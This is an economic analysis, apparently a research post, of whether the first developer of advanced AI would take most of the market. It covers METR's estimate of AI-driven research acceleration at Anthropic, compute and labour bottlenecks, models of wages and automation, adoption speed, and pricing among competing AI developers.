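METR's result changed some prominent forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which published the well-known AI 2027 scenario, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Under even their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was below 4%. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI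 so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The forecast used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The dates agree partly because the methods share evidence. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the forecast, and other methods extrapolated Anthropic's own reports of productivity or automation. If METR overestimated AI, many of the dates would move later.

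### What research compute may explain

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not research compute, which is a different input. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by *K* and the company also multiplies research compute by *K*. Effort is then multiplied by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in these proportions gives 44% to AI itself and 36% to research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports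 that Tadepalli found support in METR's interviews, where one researcher described the staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each additional unit of compute costs the company as much as the last. A developer has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers, and both become more costly as the amount grows. By Tadepalli's figures, AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. A company whose costs rose that steeply would respond to a tenfold gain in labour by only about doubling its research compute. As Barlark reports, Tadepalli concedes that costs probably do rise, and that AI deserves more of the credit if they rise steeply. He gives less weight to the objection that Anthropic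 could not move chips to research quickly enough. For AI to deserve 80% on that ground, the company would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment in a full year, and he thinks frontier companies watch how they divide their chips too closely for that.

Spending figures do not settle whether growth in compute explains any acceleration in AI progress. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. But these totals include the chips that serve customers, not just those used for research. Even if research compute had grown fourfold every year, that growth would have contributed to the earlier pace of progress too, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had sped up.

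Part of the disagreement is over whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra chips. METR could reasonably do so if the chips were worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test. But the distinction matters in a race. On Cotra's account, Anthropic needed roughly a tenfold gain in labour alone to double its progress, whereas a 2.5-fold gain in both labour and research compute would have been about enough at the start. A rival with equally good AI but no additional chips would then speed up its research by a factor of only 2.5^0.55, or 1.7.

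### Whether researchers can replace chips

Greenblatt's formula assumes that research labour and compute can partly replace each other. A clever researcher may be able to learn from one small experiment what a careless one would learn from ten large ones, or every idea may eventually need a large test, however clever its inventor. Economists measure how easily one input replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent.

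The table shows how much research effort rises when AI multiplies labour but compute stays fixed. Labour has a weight of 0.55 in every column.

| Labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 45 | 318 |

When σ is below 1, no number of AI researchers can raise effort above a ceiling, here 2.2 times its original level. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require φ above 1, meaning that ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this unlikely, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. When σ is above 1, compute hardly limits research, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1.

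The early stages of an acceleration are poor evidence about which column is right, because a threefold gain in labour has such similar effects across the columns. METR's result could still help distinguish them. If Anthropic's research went 2.5 times as fast without extra compute, the speed-up has already passed the ceiling in the first column, though it may not have if Tadepalli is right that compute grew as well.

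Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A simple regression on these figures gave σ = 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so experiments near the frontier needed more compute. The compute for one such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. A second regression that accounted for this gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

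Neither estimate deserves much weight, because there were only 27 observations and many of the wages were guesses from job advertisements and similar sources. For the second regression, Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, but the regression depends on variation in that number. Other estimates suggest that OpenAI used more compute for experiments than for final training runs that year.

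AI might also loosen the constraint by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. People have made expensive mistakes in such predictions, as the scaling advice of 2020 showed. A model that made fewer mistakes would get more out of the same chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other ways the feedback could weaken. A company needs chips to run both its AI researchers and their experiments. It also needs training compute and data to turn better algorithms into a better model, so removing one bottleneck may only expose another.

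### When rivals accelerate too

Faster progress does not by itself make a follower take longer to reach the leader's current level. Suppose two companies have equal compute and equally good AI at each stage, but one started six months earlier. The follower reaches each stage six months after the leader, however fast progress becomes.

The capability gap those six months represent can grow or shrink, depending on *r*. Suppose there is no compute limit and the leader starts one doubling ahead of its rival, with algorithms twice as efficient. By the time the leader has completed five doublings, it is seven times as efficient as its rival if *r* = 2, still twice as efficient if *r* = 1, and only 3% more efficient if *r* = 0.5. So among otherwise equal companies, the condition that produces an explosion also makes the capability gap grow. Copying becomes less useful too, because the follower falls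 further behind during a three-month training run when the leader is moving faster.

Unequal compute can lengthen the lag itself, and automating research makes this worse. Today a company with a tenth of the leader's research compute can still employ as many people, so by Greenblatt's formula its research effort is 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of the leader's. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips. A company with a tenth of the chips then has a tenth of the AI researchers and runs a tenth of the experiments, so its effort falls to 10% of the leader's. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Automated research would make the shortage of chips much more serious for companies like MiniMax and Zhipu.

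At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, with Google DeepMind in between, so each could run a comparable number of automated researchers. Automating AI research is therefore more likely to put these three large companies ahead of everyone else than to put one of them ahead of the other two, unless one gets much better AI first.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, gives a rough estimate of how much a better model speeds up research work. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If that speed-up held for all research labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would be about 1.4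 times as fast and overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. A leader that kept such an advantage for a year would add about three months to its lead. But the study covered a single task of a kind that suits AI, and a rival can buy access to the better model once the leader sells it.

Theft could remove an advantage in AI quality much faster. Lifland and colleagues think China would probably be able to steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and maybe the weights. A country that stole the weights would immediately have an equally good AI researcher, but would still need its own chips to run it. If it had an eighth of America's compute, it could run about an eighth as many copies.

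A leader may also earn more revenue and spend it on chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. RAND has simulated how this kind of feedback affects a lead.

It is not yet clear whether only Anthropic has accelerated. METR's lower estimate for all developers together could mean that rivals have sped up less, but it could also be an effect of the benchmarks. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so at least one rival has also accelerated, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their compute, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's figures. If other companies published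 figures that followed Anthropic's a few months behind, the companies would be accelerating together. If those figures stayed flat while Anthropic's kept rising, Anthropic's lead would probably be growing.

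## How much labour general AI would replace, and how fast

A lead in AI is worth only as much as the work customers give the AI to do. The third premise of the winner-take-all argument is that AGI replaces human labour across the economy, and many people who accept this premise treat the world's wages as what the winner would gain. In this section, "the leader" means a company.

### The wage bill

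US employers paid wages and salaries at an annual rate of $12.45 trillion in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Gross domestic income* (2024), a series in the Federal Reserve's FRED database. The total had grown 5.4% in a year, and at that pace it would have reached about $13.8 trillion by the third quarter of 2026.

AGI as defined above covers only cognitive work. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) puts white-collar pay at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. Graylin, a technology executive, says that many heads of AI companies and their investors expect the first developer of AGI to collect roughly that much, though he thinks the prize is illusory. He sees the same expectation in a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion. About 80% of that is "Enterprise Application", yet the world spends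 only $5–6 trillion a year on software and information technology. Graylin infers that the rest of the category must be wages SpaceX hopes to replace.

Even $30 trillion is less than a third of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so a company with no competitors that replaced every white-collar worker and kept all their pay would not receive most of world output. To receive most of it, the company would also need AI that did physical work or made the economy much larger.

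A wage bill is also a poor guide to revenue, because it is a price multiplied by a quantity and AI changes both. Suppose customers pay translators $50 a page for a million pages a year, or $50 million. AI then cuts the price to $1, and customers order ten million pages. The seller's revenue is $10 million, a fifth of the old wage bill. Customers save $49 million on the first million pages and also benefit from the nine million extra. In this example the wage bill overstates revenue and understates the value created. In other cases a wage bill can understate revenue too, since an AI system that designed a new drug might earn billions without replacing anybody.

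For work that people already do, an employer will pay no more for AI than the wages it saves, minus the cost of switching. That limit can fall if many people lose their jobs and accept lower pay elsewhere, because AI then has to compete with cheaper workers.

### Bottlenecks

AI could do half the work in an economy and earn almost none of the income. Suppose building houses takes design and construction, with one worker doing each and both counting equally. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is

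*Y* = 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*),

where *x* is the amount of design work and *y* the amount of construction. With one unit of each, output is 1. If AI makes design free and unlimited, 1/*x* disappears and output rises to 2. Better plans save the builder some time, but somebody still has to lay the bricks.

| Design work | Output | Share of income paid for design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
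| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

The last column assumes a competitive market, in which each kind of work earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Once design is unlimited, the builder receives all the income, which is four times what the builder earned before. If the designer retrains as a builder, output reaches 4 and each of them earns four times the old wage. A single seller of AI design could earn more than the table shows by limiting the supply.

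Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If the tasks that now earn a share *s* of all income become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. For cognitive work, they assume a share of one third. Making all of it unlimited would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 20% at their preferred value of 0.3. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple, and at 1 or above there would be no limit. These figures leave displaced workers idle, so the gain would be larger if they moved into the remaining jobs.

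The case for a low σ rests partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities below 1, and partly on the history of computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. As in the table, computing's share of income shrank as computing became abundant. Jones and Tonetti report that payments for computers have fallen from about 4.3% of American private-sector income around 2000 to 3.0%.

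But a general system, unlike earlier computers, might take over the bottleneck tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the past suggests how much that could matter. If no more tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950, they estimate that the American private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when.

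Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its earlier trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner than Jones expects, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that bottlenecks are the main reason the two groups disagree.

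The last few tasks to be automated make a large difference to output. If 5% of tasks always need people and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises only 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining work. If machines can also do that 5%, the limit disappears.

### If AI can do every task

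Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity, measured by the compute each task requires. People or capital can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest. Capital here includes chips, robots and factories. Wages stay above the return on capital for as long as labour is scarce, which means until the automated share of tasks reaches

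*K*/(*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured in units that do equal work. With equal amounts of each, workers lose their advantage once machines can do half the tasks. After that, there are more people than the remaining human tasks need, so some compete directly with machines and everybody's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks. Total wages then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

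How much automation raises output also depends on investment. If the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, full automation alone only doubles output, because there are no more machines than before. If capital also increases tenfold, output rises elevenfold. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

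Another of their simulations more closely resembles a world where AI can do cognitive work but not everything else. In it, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, leaving many harder ones that only people can do. Wages collapse at first, but around the ninth year investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again and wages start to grow.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives what a person's work is worth once compute can reproduce it. An employer will pay no more for the work than for the compute that could do it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, which is the nominal speed of 10 to 1,000 H100 chips. If AI needed that much compute to match a worker, and renting a chip cost, say, $2 an hour, the ceiling on the worker's wage would be between $20 and $2,000 an hour. Better algorithms or cheaper chips would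 lower this ceiling. In the model, the stock of compute keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh describe a collapse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that had no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model with fixed technology, wages also end up no lower than they would be without automation, but they first rise far above that level and then fall back. People working just before full automation could therefore become much poorer in either model. Restrepo's argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If people have to compete with AI for land or energy, they may end up worse off than before AGI.

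Some jobs might survive because automating them isn't worth the compute. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. He claims only that much of today's work may never be automated, though Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be. If all work is a bottleneck, machines in his model will do some of every kind.

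### Income for the owners of compute

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, who may not be the AI developers. Google is both, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. The model also assumes that anyone with chips can use the method for turning compute into work, so the inventor of AGI earns nothing from the invention itself. A developer that kept the method secret might charge for it, but the model does not estimate how much.

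Owning chips might not stay exceptionally profitable either. Korinek and Suh consider what happens when many tasks suddenly become possible to automate but there are too few chips to do them. At first, compute earns as much as the workers it could replace. Investors then build more of it until its return falls to that of other capital, which may take a long time. If minerals or land limit production instead, their owners receive part of the income.

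Governments can also take a share of the income from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates when that income could fund public transfers worth 11% of GDP, about the size of a basic income. If the government captures roughly 15% of the income, AI has to become five to seven times as productive at automated tasks as it is now. If the government captures 33%, AI has to become about 3.2 times as productive.

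### Why adoption takes time

These models describe the eventual state of an economy more clearly than how long it takes to reach it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster. The average also includes many poor countries, so it is a weak guide to how soon American or European firms would use AGI.

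Much of the delay comes from reorganising work. Graylin describes a study of 51 successful AI deployments that he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson. The same technology, used for the same purpose, took weeks to produce benefits in some companies and years in others. Some 77% of the hardest problems were intangible, such as managing change, improving data and redesigning processes. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI worked alone and passed difficult cases to a person, but 30% where a person had to approve its work. Because the study covered only successes, typical gains are probably smaller.

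Laws can also slow adoption, for example by requiring a doctor to sign a prescription. Korinek and Suh add that societies may want to keep humans in some jobs that machines could do, such as judge and priest. Automating physical work requires manufacturing and installing robots.

Inference compute could be another limit, but nobody knows how tight it would be. Judging by Google's share, the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the estimates of the brain's computing power that Restrepo cites, these chips could do the work of between 20,000 and 2 million people. Current models need much less compute than those estimates imply. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, so one copy producing 100 tokens a second needs about 7 × 10^12 operations a second. The same chips, working at a tenth of their nominal speed,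 could run about 270 million copies. An AGI might need far more compute per worker than R1, so the number of AGI workers these chips could run might lie anywhere between these extremes.

The pace of automation and its effect on workers would depend on whether the main limit is compute or algorithms. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate work gradually, as chips become available. If chips are plentiful and algorithms are the limit, each advance could change many jobs at once, and wages could drop suddenly.

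### Current use of AI at work

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

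Spending has grown much faster than these benefits. Graylin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. The later figure is still only about a third of one per cent of American wages, and many of Anthropic's customers are outside the United States. Graylin attributes much of the growth to novelty and expects demand to weaken. Whether or not he is right, companies can evidently buy AI quickly but seem to take longer to profit from it.

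Most forecasters expect moderate effects. Graylin cites an April 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, in which the median economist and the median AI professional both expected American growth of about 2.5% a year until 2030. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% a year between 2025 and 2050, and the median economist expected 3.5%. The 5.3% forecast is about three times the 1.7% baseline Graylin uses, although he says that none of these forecasts even doubles trend growth. At 5.3% a year, the economy would be 3.6 times as large after 25 years, compared with 1.5 times at the baseline rate.

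### Whether AGI could speed up its own adoption

How long companies took to adopt earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast they would adopt AGI, because those technologies could not help with their own adoption. People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, for example. An AGI could study how a company works, write the software to connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. It could also use the computers and documents that office workers already have. New companies could build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to reorganise.

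AI developers provide the best current evidence for this. METR's assessment suggests that AI has sped up research at Anthropic considerably within about a year. But Anthropic's staff are experts in the technology, and much of their work is programming, which suits today's models well. Deployments where AI worked with less supervision saw larger gains, which also fits the argument, although those companies may have chosen easier tasks.

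If AI were already removing the obstacles to its own use, more companies should be reporting an effect on profit, but McKinsey's figure is flat. This flat figure is weaker evidence about AGI, because current systems still need people to check their work and fit it into existing processes. A better test would be whether companies that adopt more autonomous systems see profits rise sooner than earlier adopters did.

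The faster customers adopt AGI, the more work the leader's system can replace before rivals catch up. Suppose AGI will eventually replace all white-collar work, which pays $30 trillion a year, adoption rises steadily from zero, and the leader is six months ahead. If full adoption takes ten years, customers will replace work worth about $375 billion in wages before a rival matches the system. If it takes one year, they will replace $3.75 trillion worth. Doubling the lead to a year would quadruple either amount, because the lead would last twice as long and average adoption during it would be twice as high.

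## Who is paid when several developers sell similar systems

Fast adoption gives the leader (in this section, a company) more work to sell before its rivals catch up, but customers may pay far less than the work is worth to them. The fourth premise of the winner-take-all argument is that the developer collects payment for most of what its system produces. This depends largely on how good the second-best system is.

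### The price of a slightly better model

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer when the leader's model does it and $90 when a rival's model does it, because the rival's work needs correcting. Either model costs $1 to run on the task. If the rival sells at cost, a customer who chooses it gets $90 of value for $1, a gain of $89. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $11. At that price its profit is $10, the difference in value between the two models, and the customer still gains $89.

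If only the leader can do the task, it can charge up to $100 and earn $99. A rival therefore cuts the leader's profit by 90%, even though the leader still has the better model.

Open-weight models have recently lagged the best models by about four months on average. With that lag, the leader would earn $99 per task for four months and $10 for the rest of the year, an average of about $40. If the rival's model were just as good when it arrived, the leader would average $33 per task in the first year and earn nothing after that.

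The leader can keep charging monopoly prices only if it keeps making new tasks possible. If the value of the work that AI can do doubles every year, a developer four months ahead has the only AI that can do about 21% of that work, measured by value. If it doubles every three months, the share is 60%. Faster progress lets the leader charge monopoly prices on more of its work if its lead in months stays the same.

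The example also assumes that the rival sells at cost. That is realistic if its model has open weights, because any company with chips can run the model and undercut the others. A rival with a closed model might charge $20, and the leader could then charge $30.

### Markups and the number of sellers

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out in the 19th century what happens when a few firms sell the same product and each decides how much to supply. For *N* identical firms, the markup, meaning the share of the price that exceeds the cost of one more unit, is

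(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/(*N* × ε),

where *p* is the price, *c* the cost, and ε the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%. A firm that supplies more pushes the price down for everybody but bears only its own part of the loss. The more firms there are, the smaller that part is, so they supply more and the price falls. The table uses an elasticity of 1.5 and a cost of $1.

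| Sellers | Markup | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | $3.00 |
| 2 | 33% | $1.50 |
| 4 | 17% | $1.20 |
| 10 | 7% | $1.07 |

If firms compete on price and can serve any number of customers, two identical sellers are enough to bring the price down to $1. Cournot's model is more realistic when data centres are full, because a developer with no spare chips gains nothing by undercutting its rivals.

The formula can roughly test whether customers treat AI models as interchangeable. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that cheaper tokens increase total spending on AI because firms redesign their software to use many more tokens per job. Spending rises when prices fall only if the elasticity is above 1. Two identical sellers could then have a markup of at most 50%, and four at most 25%. But Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference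 passed 60% in 2025, when the company was still much smaller than OpenAI. If Zhang and Zhang are right about demand, either customers saw real differences between the models or the industry had too little capacity to serve everybody.

Developers can charge well above their running costs and still make little profit, because they also have to pay for research and training. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, the elasticity is 1.5, and each developer needs $10 billion a year for research and training. In Cournot's model, each of three identical developers earns $14.8 billion before paying for research and training, and $4.8 billion after. If there were four, each would earn $8.3 billion before paying for research and training, which wouldn't cover it. The market can therefore support three developers, which together keep about 7% of what customers spend.

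If the market grew fourfold and research costs stayed the same, it could support seven developers. If research costs also grew fourfold, it could still support only three. High fixed costs can therefore protect a small group of developers from newcomers while using up most of the group's profit.

### What might keep customers from leaving

Users' data could turn a small lead into a large one. A better model attracts more users, whose questions and corrections help the developer improve it, which attracts more users still. Zhang and Zhang model this "data flywheel" with four developers. Each developer's stock of data grows with use and goes out of date over time. In their model a small advantage keeps growing until one firm has the market if

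θ(1 − 1/*N*) × γ(1 − α) × η*Q*/(μ*D*) > δ.

Here θ measures how strongly customers favour the more capable model, and γ(1 − α) measures how much additional data improves a model. *Q* is the amount of use, η the rate at which use produces valuable data, *D* the stock of data and μ the rate at which that data goes out of date. The right-hand side, δ, represents forces that narrow the gap between developers.

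The mechanism is plausible, but the formula has problems. When the stock of data is steady, new data exactly replaces old data, so η*Q* equals μ*D* and the last factor on the left is always 1. The formula then doesn't depend on the strength of the flywheel, which Zhang and Zhang measure as η/μ. With their baseline values (θ = 2.5, *N* = 4, γ = 1.3, α = 0.35), the left side is 1.58 and δ is 0.6, so the formula predicts a single winner in the case they present as a stable oligopoly. Elsewhere in the paper, δ makes a lagging developer's model lose value faster, which should widen the gap between developers. In one simulation, a firm that permanently raised its research spending took nearly the whole market within five years, but the model's problems make this weak evidence about the real industry.

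The flywheel would be stronger if models learned continuously on the job. Nadella agreed that the contest would be over in that case. The flywheel would be weaker if customers refused to let developers train on their data, or if rivals could get much of the benefit through distillation.

Switching costs also protect a seller. If a company that expects to run 1,000 tasks must spend $5,000 on testing and rewriting software to move to a rival, switching costs $5 per task, so the leader in the pricing example could charge $16 instead of $11. But developers who expect this later profit may compete for new customers with discounts that use it up. Software that can send each request to any of several models also reduces switching costs.

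A company that already reaches many customers may profit more from an invention than the inventor does. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the example of Royal Crown, a small drinks company that introduced the first canned cola and the first diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately, which deprived Royal Crown of any significant advantage. In AI, Google, Microsoft and Meta can put a model in front of an enormous number of existing users, but Microsoft's share of the coding-assistant market has fallen despite this reach.

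A consumer habit may also be worth less than it appears. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August expected them to bring in $1 billion over a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That was a small part of its revenue. OpenAI's president said in November that most of its revenue now came from businesses, which can compare suppliers more carefully than most consumers do.

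Some customers will pay much more for the best model, especially for long tasks in which any mistake ruins the result. Suppose a job worth $100 has 20 steps, and the leader's model gets each step right 99% of the time and the rival's 97%. The leader's model completes the whole job 82% of the time and the rival's 54%. That difference is worth about $27 per job, compared with $2 if the job had only one step. As AI takes on longer work, small differences in reliability could therefore support large differences in price. The advantage shrinks once both models are reliable enough. If they got each step right 99.9% and 99.7% of the time, it would be worth about $4 per job.

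### Chips, cloud computing and applications

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, asked why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators, customers and suppliers benefit. He argued that making money from an invention also requires what he called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and repair services. If rivals can copy the invention easily, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to obtain.

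His main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI developed it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Companies that entered later dominated the market.

Teece calls protection "tight" when a technology is easy to protect, like the formula for Coca-Cola, and "loose" when protecting it is almost impossible. Tight protection gives an innovator time to build or buy the other assets it needs. AI developers' protection falls between the two. They can keep a model's weights secret, but rivals learn from published methods, former employees and the model's answers. Teece also argues that once an industry settles on a dominant design, firms compete more on price, and access to complementary assets becomes critical. Most leading language models already use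 some form of Transformer, although developers still compete over how to train them.

Chips are the clearest case of a scarce complement. Suppose that, in the pricing example, customers want two million tasks a day but there are only enough chips for one million, so developers have to bid for them. The rival can bid up to $90 for the chip time one task needs, because a customer would pay that much for the result. The leader has to match this bid but can sell its result for $100, so it still earns $10. The $89 that the customer kept when chips were plentiful now goes to the chip owner. A shortage of compute can therefore greatly raise the price of AI without helping the leading developer, unless that developer owns chips.

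This position can be very profitable. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, a margin of 56%. OpenAI lost money in both 2024 and 2025. The comparison slightly favours Nvidia, because it sells to many industries and its customers were buying ahead of future growth. If its customers overbuild, or if Google's and Amazon's own chips become good substitutes, Nvidia's margins should fall.

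Cloud companies can rent the same data centre to any developer, so they do not need to know which one will win. They can also buy shares in a developer, which then spends the money on their computing, an arrangement Grogan describes as circular. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024, and by February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion, based on internal estimates. It also earned revenue from the computing Anthropic bought, which it keeps whatever the shares turn out to be worth. Grogan thinks such deals inflated both training costs and developers' valuations.

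Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market prospectus shows how much a developer may have to promise its suppliers. It lists seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By November the total, including other commitments and leases, was $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, well above its October sales rate of $81 billion a year. Anthropic's sales must keep growing for it to make a profit, but its contracts require it to pay its suppliers either way.

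Teece advises an innovator in this position to acquire the scarce complements. Anthropic has started to do so. Tully reports that it will buy the chips for some new data centres itself instead of leasing them from a cloud company. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic would keep more of the profit if demand stays high and bear more of the loss if it does not.

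Applications are the other important complement. A firm that sells AI to hospitals, for example, may have records, regulatory approval and doctors' trust that no model developer has. But developers can add an application's features to their own products, which Zhang and Zhang call the "wrapper trap". In their model, an application's specialised know-how shrinks unless the firm learns faster than that know-how goes out of date and the general AI model absorbs it. Applications that do little more than pass requests to a model are the most exposed, while those that depend on private data or physical equipment are safer.

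### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

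So low a share can seem implausible, given how rich some inventors become, but it follows easily from imitation. Suppose an innovation produces the same benefit every year for ever, and the innovator keeps all of it until a rival copies the innovation. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, the innovator's share of the total is

1 − e^(−0.05 × *T*),

where *T* is the number of years before the rival arrives.

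| Time before a rival arrives | Innovator's share of the total benefit |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7% |
| 7 months | 2.9% |
| 1 year | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 22% |
| 20 years | 63% |

So a complete monopoly that lasts four months captures less than 2% of the benefit. If use of the innovation grows over time, as it usually does, the share is even smaller, because more of the benefit comes after the monopoly ends.

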